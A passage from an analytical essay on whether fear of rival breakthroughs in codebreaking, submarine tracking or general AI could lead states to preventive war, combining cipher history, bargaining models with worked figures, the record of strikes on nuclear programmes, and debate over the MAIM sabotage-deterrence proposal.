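In the Second World War the German navy trusted a cipher that its enemy was reading. Its Enigma machine had about $8.9 \times 10^{20}$ possible settings, and trying them all at a million a second would have taken about 28 million years. From 1941 British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read much of the navy's traffic anyway. They guessed words that a message probably contained, such as the stock phrases of a weather report, and used machines to rule out settings that could not have produced them.

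The German navy had plenty of warning that Enigma might have been broken. In June 1941 the British sank or captured most of the supply ships that Germany had sent to support the battleship *Bismarck*. That September a British submarine appeared at a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where U-boats were meeting, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, doubted that it was there by chance. In early 1943 convoys kept steering around his waiting boats. German investigators repeatedly concluded that Enigma was safe and looked for other explanations, such as radar and direction-finding.

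Those explanations were plausible. The Allies did have good radar and direction-finding, and before attacking a convoy in the Mediterranean they often sent an aircraft to "discover" it. The German investigators wrongly accepted innocent explanations, whereas the analyst in the earlier submarine-tracker example overlooked one and became too afraid. The Germans also put too much trust in the number of settings, which protects a cipher only if the enemy has no shortcut.

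Dönitz's general unease did more to protect German communications than the inquiries did. In February 1942, although the Germans had not established that anyone was reading their messages, his Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth wheel. Bletchley Park could not read most of their traffic for about the next ten months.

Jervis's question of which mistake would do more harm is therefore easier to answer for ciphers than for attacks. Keeping a broken cipher can lose a navy a campaign, which is worse than wasting money and effort to replace a sound one. The NSA's warning was sensible even if the discoveries turn out to be of little practical use.

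### Does reading a rival's messages prevent war or invite it?

A state that reads its rival's messages learns some of the private information that Fearon identifies as a cause of war. During the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, American codebreakers read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates. Japan was demanding a battleship tonnage seven-tenths as large as America's, but the messages showed that it would accept six-tenths if pressed. The Americans held out for six-tenths and got a treaty on those terms.

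In a crisis, deciphered messages might show that the rival is not planning to attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an attack, and would have an 80 percent chance of seeing the orders if they existed. If it sees none, its estimate should fall to about 2 percent. If it had a 20 percent chance of seeing the orders, its estimate should fall only to about 8 percent. Before Pearl Harbor, the Americans were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but Tokyo had not told its diplomats about the attack.

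Messages can also cause unnecessary alarm. General staffs write plans for wars they do not intend to start, and an analyst who finds such a plan may mistake it for a decision to go to war.

The opposite argument is that codebreaking tempts a state to strike by revealing targets. In April 1943 American codebreakers deciphered the travel plans of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's main fleet, and American fighters shot down his aircraft. The two countries were already at war, so the message provided only an opportunity to attack. Before a war, such opportunities would make a disarming strike more likely to succeed, so a smaller gain would be enough to justify one.

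Few decoded messages could raise that chance much against a large arsenal. Satellites already show where missile silos are, and an attacker that located a submarine would still have to sink it. A state that had broken its rival's ciphers might feel some pressure to act before the rival changed them, but by waiting it would lose only that advantage, and its own weapons would remain as safe as before.

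A state that can read its rival's messages is therefore more likely to be calmed than tempted to attack if the rival can clearly retaliate. The danger is greater for a country like Britain, because one revealing message might be enough to locate its single submarine on patrol. The messages also reassure only the state reading them. A government that suspects a leak feels less safe, and its rival can't reassure it by citing the messages without confirming the leak.

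### Why states usually change their ciphers

In May 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read deciphered Soviet telegrams to Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union responded by moving its most important messages to one-time pads. In 1931 Herbert Yardley, who had led the American codebreakers during the Washington conference, described their work in a book. Many Japanese were furious, and their government turned to new cipher machines. In 1943 Britain replaced its main convoy cipher after learning from deciphered German messages that the Germans were reading it.

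Force would not have fixed any of these leaks. Bombing a laboratory does not remove a codebreaking method from people's heads or destroy copies of recorded messages. A new cipher makes the method useless against future messages. A government can also protect its most important links quickly with couriers, one-time pads or shared keys while it replaces the ciphers on the others. These steps cost far less than a war and usually frighten the rival less than a nuclear alert.

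However, the remedy of new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, according to an NSA estimate quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Some devices have the method for checking signatures built into their hardware. Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes a December NSA warning that such methods may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime.

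Some deadlines are closer. Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that one deadline under the NSA's new rules would arrive on 1 January. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that Google had brought its recommended date forward to 2029.

If the chance of a serious crisis is 2 percent a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one is about 4 percent over two years, 17 percent over the nine years to 2035 and 33 percent over 20 years. A government still using old ciphers in a crisis might fear that its rival could read or forge its orders. It might then authorize junior commanders to launch, as some vulnerable teams did in the wargame. It could also keep its forces off the radio, but the rival would then have less evidence that no attack was coming.

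Hurrying has risks too. Soghoian cites the FAA's router failure as an example of the havoc that network changes can cause.

Even a successful change of codes can cause alarm. The Japanese navy changed its radio call signs on 1 November 1941 and again on 1 December. American naval analysts were used to longer intervals and took the second change as a sign that Japan was preparing for large operations. They were right, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor six days later. A government that changed its codes in a crisis only to protect itself would look much the same to its rival.

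## Why a state might attack before the balance shifts: a model with numbers

A government may expect a rival's breakthrough before it can introduce quieter submarines and new ciphers, which take years. It could then try to bargain with the rival. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so some bargain should leave both better off than fighting. They may fail to reach one because of private information. Fearon gives a second reason, which can lead to war even between governments that agree on every fact.

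### A promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose both governments know that power will soon shift toward the rival. The rival does not want a war while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions now and promise more later to keep the peace. But once it is strong, it will gain by breaking that promise, and no court can make it keep its word. This is a *commitment problem*. The declining state foresees it and counts only on what the rival can hand over today, plus whatever poor terms it could still get after the shift.

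In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it lasting leverage over a country that relied on oil. Similarly, a state that could track a rival's submarines might demand more in every later dispute without ever sinking one.

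Better intelligence does not solve this problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more willing to fight during 1939 because it grew more certain about Hitler's aims. Proof that a rival is about to gain a decisive capability could likewise make a state more willing to fight.

### Two periods and one prize

A small model shows how large the shift must be for a state to gain by attacking early. Two states share a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, for example control of a disputed sea. The declining state can fight now, with probability $p_1$ of winning the whole prize for both periods, or fight later, with probability $p_2$ of winning. If it loses, it gets nothing. War reduces its payoff by $c$ in either case, so its expected payoff from fighting now is $2p_1 - c$.

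If it waits, the most the rival can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1. Later, the rival will offer just enough to make war not worth fighting. That is $p_2 - c$, or nothing if $p_2 - c$ is negative. The declining state therefore attacks, even if the rival concedes everything today, when

$$2p_1 - c > 1 + \max(0,\ p_2 - c)$$

Suppose a state's chance of winning is 70 percent now and will be 20 percent later, and war subtracts 0.1 from what it gets. Attacking now is worth (2 × 0.7) − 0.1 = 1.3. Waiting is worth 1 + (0.2 − 0.1) = 1.1, so the state attacks. If its chance were going to stay at 70 percent, waiting would be worth 1 + (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.6, and it would not attack.

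If the rival also loses 0.1 by fighting, war gives the declining state 1.3 and the rival 0.5. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 1.4 and 0.6. But the declining state can receive at most 1 of its 1.4 today, so the split depends on the rival giving it the other 0.4 tomorrow, when the rival could give as little as 0.1.

When the cost of war is this low, it cancels out of the comparison, and the condition becomes $p_1 - p_2 > 1 - p_1$. The state attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than its chance of losing today. A state with a 70 percent chance of winning today attacks only if it expects that chance to fall below 40 percent.

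War is more tempting when the future is longer than two periods, because the state would fight only once but would otherwise be weaker for good. Powell's version has infinitely many periods, and war permanently destroys a fraction $d$ of the prize. A very patient state then attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than $d/(1-d)$. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the fall has to exceed about 11 percentage points. If it would destroy a quarter, the threshold is about 33 points, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough.

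### When the shift may be imaginary

The declining state usually can't be sure that the shift is coming. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the rival's breakthrough being real. If the breakthrough is imaginary, its chance of winning stays at 70 percent. Waiting is then worth

$$1 + 0.1q + 0.6(1-q) = 1.6 - 0.5q$$

Attacking is still worth 1.3, so it is the better choice once $q$ passes 0.6. The intelligence agency would recommend war at 77 percent, the figure it wrongly reached by counting one cause three times, but not at the correct figure of 17 percent. The calculation doesn't include the rival's real capability, so a false belief can cause a war as easily as a true one.

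Doubts can keep a government below the threshold. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists doubts about powerful general AI that also apply to a narrow system. A worried state may not be certain that a decisive capability is technically possible, that the rival is on course to get it, or that the rival would use it to threaten the state's survival. A government that was 80 percent confident of each, assuming the earlier ones were true, would be only about 51 percent confident of all three.

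A rival with no breakthrough can't prove that it has none, and generous offers may not help, because they can suggest that it does have one, an effect the simple model ignores. Suppose the rival knows whether it has the capability, and both sides will know by the second period. A rival without it expects to keep only 0.4 of the prize later. Fighting is worth 0.5 to it, so it needs to keep at least 0.1 today and will offer at most 0.9. A rival with the capability would give up everything today to keep 0.9 later.

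Any offer above 0.9 therefore reveals the breakthrough and provokes the attack the rival was trying to avoid. Since the rival can safely offer at most 0.9, waiting is worth at most 1.5 − 0.5$q$, and attacking is better than waiting once $q$ exceeds 0.4 instead of 0.6.

The model also assumes that the stronger rival will keep everything both sides save by avoiding a later war. If the declining state could claim those savings instead, it would get 0.3 in the second period, and waiting would be worth 1.3, the same as attacking. The model treats each state as a single person, but Powell shows that a faction in power may choose war even when peace would be better for the country, if victory would improve its chance of staying in office.

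### The price of retaliation

The level of belief at which an attack is worthwhile stays the same until the cost of war exceeds 0.2, then rises with that cost. It stays the same at first because the declining state's later bargaining position depends on threatening a war that would also cost more.

| Cost of war to the attacker | Belief needed before an attack pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Above 60% |
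| 0.2 | Above 60% |
| 0.3 | Above 75% |
| 0.35 | Above 86% |
| 0.4 or more | An attack never pays |

If war lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.5, attacking is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth at least 1, so waiting is better even if the breakthrough is certain. This result depends on the rival conceding almost everything today and on the prize lasting only two periods. If the prize lasted three periods and the chances of winning stayed the same, attacking would again be better, worth 1.6 compared with 1 for waiting.

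The loss from nuclear retaliation would be far greater than 0.5. If it were 10, attacking would be worth −8.6, and no share of a disputed sea could justify that. Attacking could make sense only if the declining state expected to lose more than the prize by waiting. A rival that could block the declining state's retaliation might also be able to destroy that state, so the later loss could also be as large as 10. Waiting would then be worth 1 − 10$q$, and attacking would be better than waiting if $q$ were above 96 percent, or 86 percent if the rival conceded nothing. Here $q$ has to be the probability that the rival both gains the capability and is willing to use it to destroy the declining state.

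This is why a feared breakthrough that threatens a state's ability to retaliate is more dangerous than one that only makes its rival stronger. A commentary published by LawAI argues similarly that the winner of the race to general AI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, but that general AI endangers everyone, whoever wins, if it undermines deterrence.

A state could also convince itself that a war would do it little harm because it trusts its own AI. If it thought a cyber tool had a 97 percent chance of blocking the rival's retaliation, its expected loss from an attack would fall from 10 to 0.3. Attacking would then be worthwhile at a belief of 75 percent. In the wargame with 580 players, the most aggressive teams were likewise those that thought they could disable the enemy's weapons.

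Fearon doubts that even general AI could lower the cost that much. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that a threatened state has many ways to keep its deterrent, including smuggling weapons into the enemy's cities in advance.

### Does a narrow AI breakthrough fit the model?

For most nuclear states, the shift would probably be too small to make attacking worthwhile. Suppose a submarine tracker cut a state's chance of winning from 70 to 60 percent because the state still had missiles on land. If war did little damage, attacking would be worth 1.3 and waiting 1.5. Britain could suffer a much larger shift because all its nuclear weapons are at sea. But a state in Britain's position could hardly expect to defeat Russia today, and in the two-period model a state with less than an even chance of winning never attacks.

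The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Take three periods, a war cost of 0.1 and a fall from 70 to 50 percent. If the whole fall comes after the first period, attacking is worth 2.0 and waiting 1.9, so the state attacks. If the fall comes in two steps of 10 points, waiting is worth 2.1 and peace holds, because the rival can keep adjusting its concessions while the declining state still has some strength. The gradual progress that Sanchez expects in passive sonar fits the second case. A new way into a network or a cipher can appear suddenly, so it is closer to the first, although the victim can often repair the damage faster.

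AI leads have been short, but in the model even a short lead can cause a war if fighting does little damage. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning is 70 percent in the first period, 20 percent in the second and 70 percent in the third. In the second period, the rival knows that its lead is about to end. Attacking is worth 1.5 to it and waiting is worth at most 1.4, so it would attack. The declining state foresees this and strikes in the first period. A short lead should reassure the state that is behind only if retaliation would deter the leader from using the lead to attack.

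In the model, winning a war ends the threat, but that is doubtful for software. A state is more likely to bomb a laboratory or sabotage a data centre than to conquer its rival, and the rival may have copies of the program elsewhere or be able to write it again. In the two-period example, preventing a real shift raises the later payoff from 0.1 to 0.6, a gain of 0.5. A raid with probability $s$ of preventing the shift is therefore worth at most $0.5qs$, before counting any retaliation. With $q$ at 60 percent, a raid with an 80 percent chance of success is worth at most 0.24, and one with a 20 percent chance is worth at most 0.06.

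A codebreaking method would be nearly impossible to destroy. A submarine tracker is more vulnerable because it needs sensors at sea. Cutting the sensors' cables could delay it more than bombing the programmers' offices would. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

Because software is easy to copy, a state with a new AI system could also try to avoid war by giving its rival the same system. Fearon notes that a rising state can make itself safer by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers did when they compensated one another for territorial gains. But the rival might still suspect that the state had kept a better version, and a state falsely accused of having a breakthrough would have nothing to hand over.

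### Objections to the commitment-problem account

A doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, points out that nations rise and fall all the time and that large shifts in power do not always lead to war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but his claim leaves out the shifts that ended peacefully. The model can accommodate many of these, since it predicts war only when a shift is large compared with the cost of fighting. But if any peaceful outcome can be attributed to high costs, the model is hard to test unless someone measures those costs beforehand.

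Debs and Monteiro (2014) offer a better explanation in *Known Unknowns*, arguing that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, not economic growth. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If the investment is hidden, a state may be tempted to build its weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a weapon is being built. Military AI is closer to the hidden case, since outsiders can see the data centre but not what runs in it.

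The model may also overstate the harm the rival would do with its strength. According to *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state can learn about a rising state's intentions through limited containment, meaning pressure short of war. Under containment, a hostile state gains less from pretending to be friendly, so cooperation is better evidence of good intentions. In the paper's model, this evidence is strong enough to prevent war even when the shift is large, and preventive war occurs only if the two states' goals are known to conflict.

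Fearon could reply that even a well-meaning government will use a stronger bargaining position. Patell and Guest add that a state's good behaviour today may be a poor guide to how it will act once it has much more power. Its leaders may also be replaced, or having more power may change how they behave. These worries are greatest for general AI. A country that can track submarines still needs trading partners and faces its rivals' land-based missiles, so its past behaviour remains a better guide to what it will do than it would be for a country with general AI.

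Reputation might also solve the problem, because states deal with one another for decades and one that breaks a promise may suffer for it in the next negotiation. Fearon compares states facing a large first-strike advantage to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings can't protect them, because the victim wouldn't survive to retaliate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled a race between the United States and China and found that repeated play made the rivalry worse, as did the prospect of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes. Reputation should work better if a narrow breakthrough leaves the loser able to retaliate, because the loser could then punish a broken promise.

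No version of the model can predict a particular war. In the example, a government attacks if it is 61 percent sure but not if it is 59 percent sure, and no intelligence service can measure belief that finely. Gartzke's comparison with a coin toss applies to any case near the threshold.

Finally, a state may attack even if it expects no shift in the balance, because holding off a rival indefinitely costs too much. Powell shows that if two very patient states together spend 12 percent of their resources on defence, and a war would destroy only 10 percent, at least one of them would rather fight. An endless contest between AI-assisted sonar and quieter submarines could add to defence spending. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of permanent readiness might drive the United States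 to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States ended up paying for deterrence, though Eisenhower wrote that it might have to consider whether to start the war at the best moment.

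## Would a state attack over an AI programme? The record and the estimates

Eisenhower never started that war. Since 1945 states have attacked several suspected nuclear weapons programmes, but almost always in countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. No state is publicly known to have bombed a rival's laboratory or data centre to stop an AI breakthrough. Estimates of the risk therefore rely on this nuclear record and on arguments that mostly concern general AI.

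### Attacks on feared weapons, 1950 to 2026

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. A year later the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful, and some Americans wanted to attack before that lead shrank. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace. Orvil Anderson, the general who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week, and the air force suspended him. President Truman's advisers had already rejected the idea in NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950. They doubted that an atomic attack would make Moscow surrender and thought that a surprise attack would repel many Americans. They also expected the Soviet army to take most of Europe in response, which deterred them more than the Soviet bomb did.

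The United States next worried about China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow tried to interest Nikita Khrushchev in restraining it, without success. A State Department study the following year concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power very little and that bombing would at best delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used enriched uranium, so the United States had considered attacking a programme it partly misunderstood.

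Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Menachem Begin's government said that Iraq meant to build atomic bombs for use against Israel. It also said that the reactor would soon start up, and that bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then secretly expanded its uranium enrichment work, and inspectors learned its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War.

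The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the clearest case of a war over a capability that did not exist. The American government said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors who returned in late 2002 found no such programme, but officials in Washington took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding it well. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. They also found that Saddam Hussein had kept his enemies guessing partly to deter Iran. He had the incentive Fearon describes to misrepresent his strength, but his bluff also misled the United States.

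In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build one within months. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb. Nine days into the war the United States bombed three sites, and President Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. Iraq after 1981 and Iran after 2025 both suggest that bombing a programme often only postpones the problem.

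| Years | Possible attacker and target | What happened | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | United States, Soviet Union | Rejected | Yes, with a few bombs |
| 1963–64 | United States, China | Rejected | No |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Hinted at, then dropped | Perhaps, with a few bombs |
| 1981 | Israel, Iraq | Air raid | No |
| 1994 | United States, North Korea | Planned, then dropped for a deal | Perhaps, with one or two bombs |
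| 2003 | United States and allies, Iraq | Invasion | No |
| 2007 | Israel, Syria | Air raid | No |
| 2025 | Israel and United States, Iran | Air attacks | No |
| 2026 | Israel and United States, Iran | War | No |

The would-be attacker held back in all three cases where the target had, or might have had, nuclear weapons. In 1969, after deadly fighting on the border with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union opted for talks. In 1994, American planners worried mostly about North Korean artillery within range of Seoul. Three cases are too few to establish a rule. Even if the chance of an attack in each were one in three, there would be no attack in any of them about 30 percent of the time.

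Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers of a type that can carry nuclear weapons. Neither Israel nor Russia responded with a nuclear strike. Iraq and Ukraine were already at war and under heavy bombardment, so they risked less by attacking than a state at peace would have. A country that would not bomb a rival's data centre in peacetime might therefore do so during a war, such as one over Taiwan.

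*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010), is the most systematic study of the older cases. It covers cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Most of the attacks took place in a few conflicts. Allied forces attacked German and Japanese research in the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, Israel raided Osirak, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites from 1991.

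Fuhrmann and Kreps found in a statistical study that a state was more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had already fought, if the other country was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged. By these measures an American government would have grounds to fear a Chinese programme, since the two countries fought in Korea, China is a one-party state and they disagree about much of Asia. But the study covered only targets without nuclear weapons. It can help explain why Israel bombed Iraq rather than a friendlier country with a reactor, but it is little help in judging whether anyone would bomb China, which has nuclear weapons.

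### Who would attack over general AI?

Burdette and Demelash drew up a list of conditions that would make a preventive attack over AGI more or less likely, and applied it to three scenarios. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables on the list:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

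The risk of war is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and expect the first state's lead to last. Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and thought a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one.

The second finding is plausible because a state that had AGI and expected to lose its monopoly would be attacking from a position of strength, and might think the new technology protected it. The state without AGI has more to fear, but it would have to attack a rival that could already retaliate and was about to overtake it.

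History gives this finding mixed support. Israel, which most experts believe is the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, has repeatedly bombed neighbours that seemed likely to end its monopoly. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years but did not use them to preserve its monopoly. This may be because Israel could destroy a single reactor in an afternoon, whereas the Americans would have had to fight the Soviet army.

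Uncertainty could push leaders either way. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract posted by an Argentine defence university, notes that doubts about what AGI will do might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking a great risk to counter a danger they cannot measure. Johnson's advisers waited when they were unsure how much a Chinese bomb would matter, but George W. Bush's administration invaded Iraq while unsure what weapons the country had.

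Import AI concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that if belief in powerful AI makes attacks more likely, experts who convince politicians that the technology will transform the world may also be making war more likely. Keeping politicians ignorant would also be dangerous, since they might then discover the stakes in the middle of a crisis.

American analysts already treat an attack as something to plan for. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first, which would be far less dangerous than an attack. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically make its owner dominant, because the owner would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons, which might prove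 too expensive or impossible. A government that took this view would have less reason to attack, since it would expect to have time to respond after the breakthrough.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states would act. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutually assured destruction. The idea concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

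Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has a strong reason to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. If the bid succeeded, the rival could dominate the other state, and if the rival lost control of the system, everyone might suffer. Sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model and go as far as bombing data centres. It is fairly easy because large AI projects need big buildings, a great deal of electricity and thousands of chips. Since every leading state can foresee such attacks, none can expect to reach superintelligence alone, and each has a reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this situation and that governments should try to make it more stable.

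Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives a probability for each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | About 70% |
| If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

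Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole chain holds. The first two claims have a 42 percent chance of both holding, which leaves about a 17 percent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. That outcome should worry people most, though it need not mean war. The second claim covers cyberattacks, hired criminals cutting cables, assassinations of researchers and missile strikes, and Delaney thinks the milder methods are much more likely. The result is sensitive to the guesses. The chain's probability rises to 51 percent if each claim is given 80 percent, and falls to 12.5 percent if each is given 50 percent.

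Delaney gives good reasons for doubting each step. China may think that it can catch up quickly, in which case it has no need to attack. It would also have to expect fierce retaliation, especially for a strike on American soil. There is no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable, so the United States could add chips and enlarge its models gradually without ever provoking a response. Delaney partly answers this last objection by pointing out that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but is still more cautious than it would be if NATO countries never fired.

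Peter Wildeford and Delaney were more sceptical in an earlier essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). They argue that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim responds afterwards. To stop a rival's AI programme, a state would have to attack first, based on its estimate of how far the rival's research has got, and it couldn't be sure that the attack would set the research back for long.

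In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made similar criticisms. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. And a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to block an attack, which gives each side a reason to hurry. Mazarr, who restated these criticisms in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the doctrine would be profoundly destabilising.

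AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that spies and cyber commands need no new doctrine, because watching rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology is already their job. It also argues that sabotaging a bid for dominance through superintelligence is self-defence rather than coercion, because the bid can itself count as an act of war.

The first part of this reply is convincing as a prediction that states will prepare for sabotage, but it is weaker evidence that the preparations will deter anyone. Lonergan's point that deterrence works through the adversary's perception raises a serious difficulty here, because the easiest kind of sabotage depends on secrecy. If China showed American engineers that it could ruin their training runs, they would find the flaw and repair it, as with any other cyber weapon. If it kept its access hidden, the Americans would not know about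 the threat and would carry on. China could threaten missile strikes openly, but a strike on the United States is the least believable part of the plan.

The second part would be dangerous if governments adopted it. A state that regards research as an act of war can justify attacking at almost any time, and it would be relying on the same kind of uncertain intelligence that led the United States into Iraq. Nearly all such attacks would also fail the usual legal test for anticipatory self-defence.

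Even successful sabotage might achieve little. A six-month delay is longer than some measured gaps between leading American and Chinese models, so an attack could put the attacker ahead. The victim would then have its own reason to sabotage the new leader. Such an exchange can go on for years, as it has with Iran. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010 and assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists, yet 15 years later Israel and the United States still thought they had to bomb its nuclear sites.

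### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

All these estimates depend on whether a state with advanced AI could escape nuclear retaliation. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that it could not, even with AGI. An attacker would have to destroy or disable, at nearly the same time, every weapon that could reach it. Better AI can improve the plan for doing this, but the attacker still couldn't test it against the real target beforehand.

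The defender has many inexpensive ways to spoil the attack. It can disconnect its command system from outside networks, build decoys, move its weapons at random and prepare other ways of delivering them. Random movement is especially useful against AI because it leaves no pattern for a program to find. Fearon also doubts that AGI could produce a perfect defence against missiles. Without one, even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and help hostile propagandists divide whole societies.

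Fearon's argument is strong because it holds however clever the attacker is, but it requires the defender to have taken precautions. Some states have taken more than others, and Britain, for example, has fewer available than Russia.

Even if such countermeasures work, Rendall and colleagues' warning about unjustified fear in a crisis still applies. They add that Fearon and his critics may be unable to settle the question for superintelligence, since people trying to imagine how it would disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas trying to imagine how humans could defeat them. Two other contributors to the RAND collection also worry about what leaders believe. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect the technology to do, and Brundage warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first.

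Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a war breaking out in peacetime over research, but they do not rule it out. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 rather than allow Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might accept such a risk again if a rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. They think this most likely if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also note that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race could make an existing dispute more dangerous even if no one attacked a laboratory.

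The Cuban example supports both sides. Kennedy's advisers first leaned towards bombing the missile sites, which would have killed Soviet soldiers. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the crisis ended when the Soviet Union publicly agreed to withdraw its missiles and the United States secretly promised to remove its own from Turkey. Kennedy took a grave risk, but he also looked for an option that gave Khrushchev time to reconsider.

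There is little direct evidence on whether fear of losing a deterrent leads to a first strike. In the wargame with 580 players, no team that had only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, though some made accidents more likely by delegating launch authority. The invasion of Iraq shows that a false belief can start a war, but that belief was about a much weaker country. On present evidence, Rendall and colleagues are right that unfounded fear is dangerous, and the danger is more likely to come from what a frightened nuclear power does in a crisis than from a planned attack on a research programme.

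Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks the risk of war before one state develops superintelligence is significant. He bases this on Fearon's 1995 work, above all on the commitment problem. Fearon has therefore supplied both the main reason to expect such a war and, in his later work, the main reason to doubt it. The two positions are compatible as long as the state tempted to attack still believes that its rival can retaliate.

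### A game in which both sides choose sabotage

Root used formal games to examine the same rivalry. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is the better choice for each whatever the other does, so they sabotage each other.

In *Against racing to AGI*, a table of payoffs for a race to AGI gives each country 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If sabotage replaces racing in the table, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 points for holding back and 4 for sabotage. If it expects sabotage, it gets 0 for holding back and 2 for sabotage. The country does better by sabotaging, whatever it expects its rival to do.

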